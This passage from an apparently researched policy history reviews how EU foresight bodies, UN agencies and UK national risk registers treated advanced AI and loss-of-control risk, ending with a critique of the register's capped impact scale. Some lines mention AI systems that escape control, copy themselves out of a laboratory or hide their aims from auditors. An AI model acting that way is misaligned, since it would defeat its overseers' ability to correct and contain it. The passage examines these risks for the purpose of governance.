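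Most of STOA's other work was about AI that already existed. Its March 2019 publications also covered disinformation, political polarisation and algorithmic decision-making (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2021). In 2020 Boucher wrote a longer study of how AI works, why it matters and what can be done about it. That year's ethics study drew on interviews with John Havens, who worked on an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London.

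The Parliament passed two large resolutions on AI in this period. *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* dealt with jobs, industry and "human-centred" development, and passed in February 2019 by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions. The second resolution asked the European Commission to propose a framework of ethical principles and legal obligations for AI. It passed in 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to Parltrack. The Commission had its own foresight staff and did not depend on STOA for ideas.

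The European Parliament's request, the resolution *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), opens with a list of the texts behind it, including *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* and other briefings and studies prepared for STOA. Members therefore had the collection on record when they voted, but citing it as a whole does not show which of its four authors, if any, had persuaded them. The request resembles Metzinger's call for a European charter and fits Bentley's wish for rules on AI already in use. But Metzinger had noted in 2018 that many groups around the world were already working on the ethics and law of AI, so members could have taken the idea from any of them.

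## Foresight inside the EU institutions

Besides the European Parliament's STOA panel, three groups inside the EU institutions wrote about the future of AI before 2023. ESPAS, a foresight network the institutions share, published reports on world trends to 2030. The European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC), the European Commission's in-house think tank until 2019, gave policy advice. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, studied AI and tried to measure its progress. In 2018 the EPSC repeated Stephen Hawking's warning about human survival but applied it to a different subject. About three years after ChatGPT's release, an ESPAS paper listed losing control of AI as an existential risk.

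### ESPAS and the world in 2030

The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS) started on the Parliament's initiative and received its first funding from the EU's 2010 budget. Réchard describes its trend reports as a European version of the US National Intelligence Council's Global Trends. Like the council, ESPAS wrote for leaders about to take office, in this case the incoming presidents of the EU institutions. Under a rule similar to the council's, it described challenges without proposing specific policies.

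In March 2015 the network published *Global Trends to 2030*, which projected that "autonomous decision-making processes will rapidly rise". It predicted that by around 2025 self-teaching algorithms would let vehicles, small drones and humanlike robots operate on their own. It also predicted that robots and AI would replace people in repetitive factory work and even in household services.

ESPAS thought that several technologies together might start a true industrial revolution. Karnofsky used the same comparison a year later to define transformative AI, but ESPAS was thinking of new business models, energy systems and patterns of competition. Its concern was unemployment, and it wrote that the last industrial revolution had wiped out almost 40 percent of jobs, with social effects that lasted for decades.

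Each trend in the report has a short list of "wild cards" (unlikely events with large effects). For technology, ESPAS chose breakthroughs in life expectancy, a major cyber-war, and a backlash over ethics, religion, inequality or privacy. The technology chapter does not discuss machines as capable as people, so it stays on the first of the six steps for catastrophic risk from AI.

The chapter also contains a fictional news bulletin from 2030, in which governments have narrowly avoided a chain reaction of debris in orbit. A collision of fewer than a dozen satellites would have created 60,000 fragments and destroyed half of the world's capacity in space. At the end, ESPAS adds that "independent decision algorithms" and the data from countless sensors have led to new kinds of conflict. It gives the algorithms only half a sentence but explains how the debris disaster would start, spread and cause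 damage, perhaps because engineers had already worked out how orbital debris multiplies.

The next report, *Global Trends to 2030* (Gaub, 2019), kept the same horizon, by then only eleven years away. Florence Gaub was deputy director of the EU's Institute for Security Studies. The Parliament's research service and other parts of the network also contributed (Noonan, 2019).

ESPAS's *Global Trends to 2030* (2019) sorts developments into mega-trends, which are already under way and nearly impossible to change within a decade, and catalysts, which move faster and are less certain. AI in general fits among the catalysts, but AGI fits neither group well because in 2019 it was a possible event rather than an observable trend. The scheme leaves room for human decisions, since ESPAS regarded foresight as "much more about shaping the future than predicting it". This approach suits a technology whose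 dangers depend on what its developers do, but it requires someone to describe those dangers first.

### Hawking's warning, changed

Unlike ESPAS, the EPSC could tell the Commission what to do. It published a note called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* in March 2018, the same month as STOA's four essays. Delft Design for Values' *The Age of AI* (2018) mentions that the AI researcher Virginia Dignum took part in a high-level policy hearing connected with the note.

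PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* reprints the note's summary, which begins with Hawking's remark that AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst. The EPSC then wrote that AI "used in bad faith" could lead to totalitarianism and war and, according to Hawking, endanger "the very survival of humankind".

The fear Hawking was known for did not depend on anyone meaning harm, so the EPSC misplaced the danger by tying it to misuse. This affects policy, because a government that fears misuse will concentrate on who has access to AI and what they do with it. That would not help if a well-meaning laboratory built a system it could not control.

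The EPSC's main recommendations come under four headings:

- An environment for AI, with more computing power, better algorithms and more data.
- A competitive advantage for Europe. The EPSC admitted that strict privacy rules looked like a handicap against China, but expected them to pay off in the long run.
- Skills and talent, along with social safety nets for people whose jobs are automated.
- A "human-centric" approach, with high quality standards, continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society, and updated competition policy.

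Officials could have used standards and monitoring to address loss of control, but none of the four headings covers human survival. Under the last heading, the EPSC was worried about inequality and imbalances of power. The summary mentions the six steps but doesn't describe them.

The EPSC also wanted "ambitious and rapid deployment" and a European stake in what it called a heated race between the United States and China. In STOA's collection, Brundage and Metzinger had both warned that races cause developers to neglect safety. The EPSC hoped that Europe could compete while writing global rules. This is possible, and a region with no AI industry might struggle to get others to follow its rules. But an extra competitor also gives the others another reason to hurry.

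### What the Joint Research Centre could measure

The Joint Research Centre has a narrower mission, which Nativi's *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC* describes as supporting EU policy with independent evidence. The centre held its first internal workshop on AI in May 2018 at Ispra, in northern Italy, and published *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective* that December.

In that report, the Joint Research Centre described AI as "currently limited to narrow and well-defined tasks". It worried that the leading methods were opaque even to specialists and that systems inherited human bias from their data. It wanted Europe to open up access to data, as successful internet companies had done, and to develop strong methods for evaluating AI. The centre's *Launch of Flagship report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) added that "we still know very little" about how AI would affect thinking,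 decisions, relationships and jobs.

It was accurate to describe AI as narrow in 2018, but an official planning for 2030 would have wanted to know how long that would remain true. The Joint Research Centre took up that question through AI Watch, a project to monitor AI that it ran with the Commission's digital policy department.

Martinez-Plumed, Gomez Gutierrez and Hernandez-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, began with a problem that White House officials had also faced, the lack of good tools for telling which achievements were close. They wrote that many announced breakthroughs amounted to a much-cited paper or a good score on a particular test, and that people also underestimated what existing systems could do.

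They borrowed technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that engineers had long used for spacecraft and other hardware. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 4, the technology works in a laboratory. At level 7, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in the setting where people will use it. At level 9, the finished system has been proven in use.

A single readiness level is misleading for AI, because the same technology can be ready for an easy version of a job and far from ready for a hard one. The researchers therefore plotted readiness against generality, meaning the breadth of what a system can do. This table uses household cleaning as an example, and its levels are only illustrative.

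| What the robot can do | Breadth | Readiness in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum a flat floor | Narrow | 9, because shops sell robots that do it |
| Vacuum, mop and pick up clutter in an unfamiliar home | Wider | About 4, if prototypes manage it in a laboratory |
| Do all the routine housework a person does | General | 1 or 2, because researchers understand the problem but have no working machine |

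On a chart, the three points form a line that falls steeply as the work gets broader. Martinez-Plumed and colleagues found this general pattern across the technologies they studied. Narrow abilities could reach high levels, but more general ones could not yet reach even low levels. They used how the points moved over time to forecast short-term and medium-term trends. If the right-hand end of a line rose over several years, the technology would be becoming more general, even if nobody was selling it yet.

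The readiness chart improved on the milestones in the 2016 White House report, such as a housecleaning robot, because officials could have used it to record partial progress towards each one.

The charts have two weaknesses, though, as a warning system for dangerous AI. First, readiness measures whether people can rely on a system in ordinary use, but an unreliable system can still be dangerous. A program that could copy itself out of a laboratory might still be at level 4. Second, a separate chart for each technology can fail to show that a system spans several of them. A chart of translation software, for example, would have shown GPT-3 only as a translator.

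*Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2021), a journal version of the work, acknowledges a grant to José Hernández-Orallo from the Future of Life Institute. The institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter on AI that Hawking signed in 2015. So at least one person measuring AI for the Commission had support from people who took the risk of catastrophe seriously, although the grant does not mean that the charts were designed to warn of it. A larger team (Martinez Plumed, Caballero Benítez and colleagues, 2022) revisited the readiness levels in the year ChatGPT came out.

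AI Watch also produced a history of AI's "winters" and "springs", when interest and funding fell or rose, and concluded that AI's future was uncertain. The history helps counter hype, but it could also lead officials to expect another winter and put off preparing.

### The Commission's Strategic Foresight Reports

After the EPSC closed, the Commission made foresight a regular part of its work and, in 2020, began publishing Strategic Foresight Reports. The 2020 edition covered resilience after the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2021 edition covered Europe's ability to act independently of other powers, and one of its ten areas for action was stronger capacity in data management, AI and other advanced technologies. In 2022 the Commission examined how the green and digital transitions could support each other, for example through digital tools that cut emissions from energy, transport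 and farming.

The Commission was already pursuing all of these goals, and the reports presented AI mainly as something that could help achieve them. Tying foresight to current goals is a sensible way to make it useful to busy officials, and the Commission says it builds the results into policymaking, planning and preparedness. But this approach makes it easy to leave out a danger that no department is working on. The National Intelligence Council had more distance from policy, and it still gave runaway AI only one sentence.

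The 2025 edition of the Commission's Strategic Foresight Report looks ahead to 2040 and beyond under the slogan "Resilience 2.0". According to CADE's *The EU's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, the Commission now regarded frontier AI (the most capable systems) as advancing faster than any previous technology and bringing new security challenges. Creatives Unite's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) lists technology and research as the third of eight areas for action, with AI aligned with European values as one aim. The 2023 US research plan used "alignment" in the same broad sense.

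The same edition presents the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as part of the strategy. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Under it, developers of the most capable models should assess several severe risks, including loss of control. European regulators had therefore reached something close to the sixth step, a duty to act, through product regulation, without needing a foresight unit to write a scenario first.

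The Commission called the 2025 report transitional and promised to use its full range of foresight methods from 2026.

### AGI in the latest foresight papers

The 2024 trends report from ESPAS, which looks ahead to 2040, found that AI could be the biggest technological disruptor for Europe since the Second World War. ESPAS quotes that finding at the start of *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040*, a paper that cites EU strategies from as late as October 2025. Experts from the Commission, the Parliament and the European Court of Auditors worked on the paper with outside specialists. They reviewed the literature, held a workshop, interviewed experts and put questions to AI models that the Joint Research Centre manages.

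The first risk listed in the summary is "the existential one for humanity" of losing control of AI once it exceeds the brightest people. ESPAS uses the usual definition of AGI and says AGI could develop into superintelligence, depending on scientific advances and policymakers' choices. It reports that some experts expect AGI within two or three years and others in a decade or later.

The chapter on risks devotes one paragraph to control, between paragraphs on errors in AI output and on disinformation. ESPAS says that such systems could become highly autonomous and need little or no human input. It cites as evidence the International AI Safety Report, the March 2023 public appeal for a pause in training more powerful models, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI. Elsewhere it adds that companies know much more about their systems than governments do, and that competition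 may lead companies to give risk management lower priority.

This only just reaches the third step. ESPAS gives a reason for concern and names the people who share it, but does not describe how people would lose control or what would happen next. Häggström and Bostrom had gone further years earlier.

The summary warns about AGI, but in the chapter on opportunities ESPAS writes that quantum computing will speed up AGI's development, and presents this as a benefit of combining the two technologies. If the warning is right, faster development may not be a benefit. The strategic issues in the summary are mostly about skills, investment, European autonomy and standards, but they also include adapting risk assessment to the new technologies, which could cover loss of control.

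*The futures of artificial intelligence*, an EU publication from May 2026, is the final report of a study on European research and innovation. It presents three scenarios and discusses deep uncertainty about how AI will develop, which the US National Intelligence Council had left out of its scenarios for 2040. The report's three priorities are to act under uncertainty, to make Europe more competitive by adopting AI more widely, and to find a distinctly European path.

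Some outside researchers think papers of this kind are not enough. The Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI*, which RAND Europe (2025) published in December 2025, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful mental work. It judges that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, and could change the global distribution of power. It argues that Europe lacks both a comprehensive understanding of this possibility and a strategy for it. ESPAS had shown some awareness by defining AGI and naming the main danger, but in a paper that also had to cover quantum computing and cybersecurity. *The geopolitics of AGI* calls for the Commission's president to order a separate AGI Preparedness Report, with the same political authority as Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

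## The United Nations, from UNICRI to Our Common Agenda

Ten years before the Centre for Future Generations asked for a European report on AGI, Nick Bostrom explained to diplomats at UN headquarters in New York why people might be unable to control a superintelligence. UNICRI, a small UN institute that studies crime, helped organise the event and later opened a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague, which came to specialise in policing. Our Common Agenda, Secretary-General António Guterres's 2021 report on the UN's future, discussed existential risk, but its proposals were for handling global dangers in general.

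### Superintelligence at a meeting on weapons materials

On 7 October 2015, the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) and Georgia's mission to the UN held a side event at the General Assembly, attended by 130 people from more than 65 countries. The main subject was how countries should prepare for accidents and crimes involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Georgia had been the first country to adopt a national plan for this with UNICRI's help, and it wanted others to follow.

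The event also included a briefing on AI, which Bostrom led with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom told the delegates that the control problem was unsolved. Gizmodo reported his warning that the solutions people think of first turn out to fail on closer examination, and that researchers would need working control methods before anyone built a superintelligent system. He made four recommendations:

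- establish a field of research on the control problem;
- attract leading mathematicians and computer scientists to it;
- get safety researchers and AI developers to work closely together;
- have everyone involved in long-range AI projects commit to developing the technology for the common good of humanity.

None of these required a treaty, and governments could have helped with the first two simply by paying for them.

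Bostrom also argued that the largest existential risks are man-made. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) quotes him as saying that people had survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, but would introduce "entirely new phenomena" this century. Humanity's long record of survival is good evidence about old dangers but very weak evidence about a technology that did not exist before.

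UNICRI's account of the event, *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), describes a different danger, that AI would appeal to terrorists, who might use autonomous machines to deliver dangerous materials. UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, spoke of preventing the "deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs". The account does not mention Bostrom, Tegmark or the control problem.

A year earlier, Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and two other scientists had written that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". UNICRI's guests had come to talk about whether AI could be controlled, but UNICRI wrote only about who controls it, as the European Commission's think tank did in 2018.

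The event reached the third of the six steps, but as with the European Parliament's essays, only outside experts did the arguing.

### The centre in The Hague

UNICRI started a programme on AI and robotics in 2015. Its senior strategy adviser, Irakli Beridze, gave a talk in The Hague in November 2016 with slides titled *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze, 2016). He began with the growth of military robots from a handful in 2003 to tens of thousands. He suggested that AI could help predict disease outbreaks and that robots could inspect contaminated sites for chemical weapons. His examples of new risks were a drone carrying radioactive material that had landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office, and night flights over French nuclear facilities. Long-term risk came next, in a slide titled "An Existential Risk?", before he moved on to international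 law.

Smith had announced the new centre that September. It aimed to improve understanding of the "risk-benefit duality" of AI and robotics, mainly by collecting and spreading knowledge. UNICRI planned a risk assessment, training, expert meetings and conferences. The announcement did not limit the centre to crime or commit it to studying superintelligence.

The topics stayed broad for several months. In February 2017 UNICRI held a workshop in Cambridge for journalists and security professionals (UNICRI, *Understanding the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and robotics*, 2017). The speakers included Kyle Scott from Bostrom's institute, Stephen Cave, who worked on the future of intelligence at Cambridge, and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield. Sharkey said the threat came from how people applied AI rather than from its development, and hoped journalists would stop writing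 about "terminators". At the Geneva motor show in March, Beridze listed cyberattacks on cars, privacy and lost jobs among the risks (*How artificial intelligence and machine learning will change vehicles and transport*, 2017).

On 7 September 2017, UNICRI and the Netherlands signed the agreement to host the centre, according to IISD's *UN Agencies Warned of Dangers, Need to Foster AI for Global Good*. Later that month, Dawn's *Robots could cause war, joblessness, says UN* (2017) quoted Beridze as worrying that societies could become unstable if they adapted too slowly. But UNICRI's *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, written after the agreement, defined the centre's work as understanding AI "from the perspective of crime and security".

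By the following summer, the centre was working mainly on policing. In July 2018 it met with INTERPOL in Singapore for what they called the first global meeting on AI and robotics for law enforcement. UNICRI's *Tackling future policing challenges with AI and robotics* (2018) reports that about 50 participants from 20 countries discussed virtual autopsies, crime prediction and patrol robots. Beridze, by then head of the centre, told the Global Initiative (2018), an organisation that studies organised crime, that UNICRI had focused on criminal justice, crime prevention and security since the centre opened in 2017. The change therefore happened between March 2017 and July 2018, probably around the time of the Dutch agreement.

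In April 2019 UNICRI held another event with Georgia at UN headquarters, this time joined by INTERPOL, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. The title of UNICRI's *High-Level Event* (2019) now referred to the future of "Crime, Terrorism and Security". UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) lists eight priority areas for the centre, including deepfakes, facial recognition and the sexual exploitation of children online, but none concerns losing control of advanced AI.

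This change was smaller than it looks, because UNICRI's invited speakers had supplied most of the discussion of superintelligence, and UNICRI itself had been interested in misuse from the start. It gave up a broad remit under which somebody could have studied the long-term danger, but no such project was under way. In an interview with Launch Consulting (2022), Beridze still mentioned existential risks among AI's possible long-term consequences, and then explained that the centre worked on crime, justice and human rights.

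### The digital cooperation panel and the Roadmap

In July 2018, the same month as the Singapore meeting, Guterres set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, chaired the 20-member panel. It published its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019.

In its recommendation on AI, the panel asked designers to make the decisions of autonomous systems explainable and to keep people accountable for how the systems were used. It called for audits and certification schemes to check that systems met engineering and ethical standards, and said that machines should not make life-and-death decisions.

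That last principle is mainly about weapons. A rule can forbid a general to delegate the choice of targets to a drone, but it would not help much against a machine that people could not stop. Audits would be more useful, if the auditors knew how to test whether a system was hiding its aims.

Guterres replied to the panel in the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020). His two examples of how AI could compromise people's safety and agency were autonomous weapons and deepfakes, and he repeated his call for a worldwide ban on the weapons. He then described three gaps in how governments were dealing with AI:

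1. Developing countries were largely missing from the main international discussions.
2. There were more than 160 sets of ethical principles for AI, but no common platform to bring them together.
3. Public authorities needed more expertise to oversee the technology.

Filling these gaps would have helped with almost any problem AI might cause. But neither the panel's recommendation nor Guterres's reply on AI discusses systems as capable as people. Both remain on the first of the six steps for catastrophic risk from AI.

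Guterres dated the Roadmap 29 May 2020, one day after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, so he could hardly have taken that system into account. But he promised an advisory body of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups to give guidance on AI that was, among other things, "safe". Such a body could have followed GPT-3's successors and told him when the outlook for AI changed. He did not appoint his High-level Advisory Body on AI until October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* names the body's co-chairs as Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister for AI, and James Manyika of Google.

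### Existential risk in Our Common Agenda

Meanwhile, existential-risk researchers were reaching the UN by another route. The UN's 2020 *Human Development Report* includes *Existential risks to humanity*, an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. On 10 September 2021 Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a set of proposals for reforming international cooperation that used much of the researchers' vocabulary.

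Avital Balwit co-wrote *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* for the effective altruism community, which had taken a strong interest in these risks. The summary called the UN's interest unexpectedly strong and noted that Guterres referred explicitly to "future generations", "long-termism" and "existential risk". It listed the dangers he treated as extreme or even existential: biological risks, nuclear weapons, advanced technologies, and environmental disasters including climate change.

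That list does not name AI, although "advanced technologies" could include it. Elsewhere in the report, Guterres recommended regulating AI to align it with "shared global values", a broad sense of alignment that the 2023 US research plan shares. The report reaches the second step at most, because it could support a reader's existing worry about superintelligence but does not explain the problem to someone who had never heard of it.

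Guterres also described two possible futures. The United Nations' *The future of international cooperation* presents them as a breakthrough to a greener and safer world and a breakdown into perpetual crisis, in which COVID-19 keeps mutating. He complained that technology was advancing "without guard rails", a phrase that applies equally to loss of control, disinformation and surveillance.

The Oman Observer's *Will we survive the next 100 years?* reported that Ord later pointed to Guterres's report as a sign of growing interest in preventing human extinction. Ord put the chance that humanity would not survive the next hundred years at about one in six, admitting that this was a very rough estimate, and thought competition to build AGI would probably lead developers to cut corners on safety. The UN had started to use his category of risk but had not adopted his reasons for including AI in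 it.

### A report, a laboratory and an emergency platform

Three of Guterres's proposals would have given the UN a way to study extreme risks or respond to them.

- **A Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report** would come out every five years.
- **A Futures Lab** would assess how policies might affect future generations and report regularly on large trends and catastrophic risks. IISD's *Secretary-General Unveils Vision for Future-Oriented UN* describes its purpose as better prediction of the effects of policy over time.
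- **An Emergency Platform** would bring together governments, UN agencies and others during a complex global crisis. It would be a set of arrangements that took effect when a crisis was large enough, rather than a permanent organisation.

The Futures Lab looked the most useful for advanced AI, since its staff could have developed a scenario and revised it as the technology changed. A report every five years would be slower. If the UN had published one in September 2021, the next would have been due in September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. The Emergency Platform would start work only once a crisis had begun. That makes sense for a pandemic, but Bostrom had told the delegates in 2015 that people needed to solve the control problem in advance.

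In 2022 the Millennium Project, a futures research think tank, advised Guterres's office on the foresight proposals. Its *Five UN Foresight Elements of Our Common Agenda* (2022) gives the results of a Delphi study, in which participants can see one another's answers and revise their own. The study covered the Futures Lab, the risk report, a summit on the future, a special envoy for future generations, and a plan to turn the dormant Trusteeship Council into a foresight body. (The UN had created the council to supervise territories on their way to self-government, and none remained.) The study was about how to organise foresight at the UN, not which dangers to examine first.

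Governments took up the proposals at the Summit of the Future in September 2024, where they adopted the Pact for the Future. They weakened the Emergency Platform considerably. They asked the Secretary-General to consider how the UN could respond better to "complex global shocks" within his existing powers, instead of approving arrangements that would take effect in a crisis. The Futures Lab survived as a service that helps UN bodies use foresight in their planning.

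The governments went further on AI in a digital agreement attached to the pact, where they decided to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular international dialogue on how to govern it. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. This gave AI its own institutions at the UN, outside the general system for catastrophic risks that Guterres had proposed.

The first Global Risk Report came out in July 2025, almost four years after he suggested it. The UN based it on a survey of more than 1,100 people in 136 countries about 28 global risks. Like GAO's 2018 questionnaire to American security agencies, the survey collected opinions. Governments can learn from such a ranking which dangers worry informed people, but not how likely a loss of control is or how one would unfold.

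### Whether the UN could have gone further

UNICRI's record partly supports the view that the UN heard about the danger early and then lost interest. Diplomat Magazine (2025) describes UNICRI's mandate as covering crime prevention, justice and "emerging security threats". A machine that nobody can control would surely count as such a threat, and UNICRI had planned a risk assessment when it announced the centre. It did not need new authority to write a paper on how control might fail.

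UNICRI may have needed someone to want a paper on superintelligence before writing one, and no government had asked it to work on the subject. UNICRI (2019) lists the centre's supporters as the Dutch foreign ministry, the city of The Hague and the computing company 1QBit. Police forces had immediate uses for advice on facial recognition and deepfakes, and UNICRI was well placed to give it because it was founded to study crime.

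The other reading is that the UN had no mandate to do more. This explains the limits of its action more convincingly than the limits of its research. UNICRI could not inspect a laboratory or make a company disclose anything, and Guterres could propose an emergency platform but not create one that governments did not want. But governments can enlarge the UN's mandate when they choose. Guterres recalled in the Roadmap that the General Assembly's first resolution, in 1946, had dealt with the discovery of atomic energy. By then the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what atomic weapons could do, whereas the case for fearing superintelligence in 2021 still rested mostly on argument.

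A mandate might not have been enough either. In Daniel Faggella's podcast episode *Can the UN Help with Global AGI Governance?*, Beridze contrasted advanced AI with chemical weapons, which were narrow in purpose, outdated and, in the end, unwanted. He expected AI to be much harder to govern because it is useful for almost everything and every country wants it. This is a strong reason to doubt that the UN could have restricted AI before 2023, but a weaker excuse for not describing the danger, because UNICRI could have brought rival governments together to work out the worst outcomes, as Metzinger suggested in 2018, without asking any of them to give up the technology.

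## National risk registers that left AI out

HM Government's *National Risk Register*, published in December 2020, lists 38 risks that could seriously disrupt the UK within the next two years. The list includes droughts, company failures and attempts to undermine the democratic process, but not AI. The register's only sentence on AI is in a passage on long-term trends, and it says the government expected AI to change the economy and the way people work.

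The omission mattered because a UK department responsible for a risk on the register has to plan for it. UNICRI could invite Bostrom to speak and STOA could publish Häggström's essay without anyone having to act on either.

### How a risk gets in

The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which covered about 130 risks in 2019. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes how officials compiled the classified document:

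1. A department searches its own policy area for risks. The environment department, for example, looks for environmental ones.
2. It writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, after consulting scientists, other departments and industry.
3. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team responsible for emergency planning, challenges the scenario with help from independent experts.
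4. The department scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact.
5. Scientific advisers and ministers review the assessment and approve it.
6. A lead department takes ownership of the risk, and its secretary of state becomes responsible for the plans. The secretariat acts as a referee but has no power to audit them.

Officials also send the less secret version of the assessment to local resilience forums, where police forces, councils and hospitals use it to write plans for their own areas.

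The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) included only events that qualified as civil emergencies, would do a minimum amount of harm, and had at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the UK within five years. For terrorism and other attacks, officials used a plausibility score instead. By 2019 officials were assessing risks only two years ahead, which the House of Lords later criticised.

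Very capable AI fits poorly into this process because a system that outperformed people in nearly every field would not clearly belong to any one department. In June 2021 the prime minister announced an Office for Science and Technology Strategy, whose staff would look for emerging technologies. They could have filled the gap, but the House of Lords reported that the government had no plans to use their findings in the NSRA.

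Likelihood is also hard to assess for advanced AI. For accidents and natural hazards, officials rely on data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intentions and abilities against the target's weaknesses. A laboratory losing control of an AI system would have been an accident, but there were no past cases to count. The method for attacks works better without past cases, but it requires someone who intends harm. GAO's 2018 classification of threats had a similar gap. Officials could still have asked experts for a rough estimate, as Müller and Bostrom did when they surveyed researchers about human-level AI.

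### The editions up to 2020

The UK government first published the register in 2008, and the risks it added in 2012, 2013 and 2015 did not include AI. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2012) added volcanic eruptions abroad and severe space weather, and the 2013 edition added severe wildfires. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1* (2015) added poor air quality.

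| Edition | Period covered | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Five years | No entry; officials leave out risks that are likely only in the longer term |
| 2013 | Five years | No entry; officials leave out "longer-term trends such as technological advances" |
| 2015 | Five years | No entry; the same rule on technology |
| 2017 | Five years | No entry, and no mention in the section on cyber attacks |
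| 2020 | Two years | No entry; one sentence among the long-term trends |

AI may have been on the secret list even though it was missing from the public one. Officials combined the classified risks into broader groups for publication, partly because some were sensitive. In 2012 and 2013 they also had a reserve list of about 40 possible risks that did not yet meet the definition of an emergency. The Cabinet Office gave asteroid strikes on populated areas, large earthquakes in the UK and plant diseases as examples of risks that officials had considered and rejected. Readers of the public list could not tell whether officials had considered AI.

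Mentioning AI under another risk would not have been equivalent to giving it its own entry. If officials had written that criminals might use AI to break into hospital computers, they would still have been scoring a cyber attack and planning how to stop intruders and restore computers. The 2017 register's section on cyber attacks describes the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, but does not mention AI. The 2020 register added a section on disinformation. AI can help people produce disinformation, but a plan to counter disinformation is of little use against a system that nobody can control.

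In the 2020 sentence, officials paired AI with quantum technologies and predicted "shifts in how our economy functions". They thought much of this change might be beneficial and referred readers to the government's Technology Innovation Strategy. They did not score any of the long-term trends for likelihood or impact. Because the sentence is about work and the economy, the register remains at the first of the six steps for catastrophic risk from AI.

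The rule against trends explains why AI had no score, but not why officials wrote so little about it. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) applies the same rule to antimicrobial resistance, in which drugs stop working against infections, yet that edition gives the problem its own section. Officials estimated that a widespread outbreak could give about 200,000 people a blood infection that existing drugs could not treat effectively, and that about 80,000 of them might die. The government already had a five-year strategy, a steering group and a review ordered by the prime minister. By 2020 drug resistance had become number 27 on the list of 38.

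Drug resistance was easier to write about because it was already killing people. A 2016 review estimated that it killed at least 700,000 people a year worldwide, and health officials could project future deaths from such figures. Nobody could make a similar projection for AI in 2015, but officials could have described the disagreement among researchers, as the White House did in 2016.

### A scale that stops at 1,000 deaths

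Even if officials had written an AI scenario, their scoring would have hidden how bad it was. In 2020 they scored each risk on seven kinds of impact, including harm to people, economic damage, and disruption to essential services such as power and health care. They then combined the results into one of five levels. These are the bands for deaths and economic cost:

| Level | Deaths in the UK | Economic cost |
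|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 8 | Less than £10 million |
| B | 9 to 40 | £10 million to £100 million |
| C | 41 to 200 | £100 million to £1 billion |
| D | 201 to 1,000 | £1 billion to £10 billion |
| E | More than 1,000 | More than £10 billion |

HM Government describes the bands as indications rather than strict criteria, but no risk can go above level E.

A hypothetical national power failure in winter that kills 1,100 people and costs £11 billion would be in the top band for both deaths and cost. So would a hypothetical catastrophe that kills 20 million people, around 30 percent of the UK's population, and wrecks the economy. If the power failure also reached the top band for the other kinds of impact, the two disasters would get the same overall score, although the second kills about 18,000 times as many people. If they were also equally likely, they would occupy the same square of the matrix,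 the chart on which officials plot likelihood against impact.

The upper limit of each band for deaths is about five times that of the band below. If officials had extended the scale at that rate, the power failure would still be at level five and the catastrophe would be at level eleven.

The ceiling hides differences in size that affect how much a country should spend on preventing a disaster. An emergency planner could defend it on the grounds that either disaster would require everything the government had, so a finer score might not change the response. But the larger disaster would also leave few people to carry out a response.

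The likelihood threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose the power failure has a 1 in 20 chance of happening within five years, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 25,000 chance. Under the rule of 2015 and 2017, officials would list the power failure and leave out the catastrophe, even though multiplying deaths by probability gives 55 expected deaths for the power failure and 800 for the catastrophe.

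That calculation depends on invented probabilities. If the chance of the catastrophe were 1 in 25 million, the expected deaths would fall from 800 to less than one, and nobody in 2020 had good enough evidence to tell those two probabilities apart for AI. Multiplying probability by death toll would therefore be an unwise way to rank AI against floods. But the size of the possible loss is a good reason to find out more about its likelihood, and officials were unlikely to do that for a risk that wasn't in the register.

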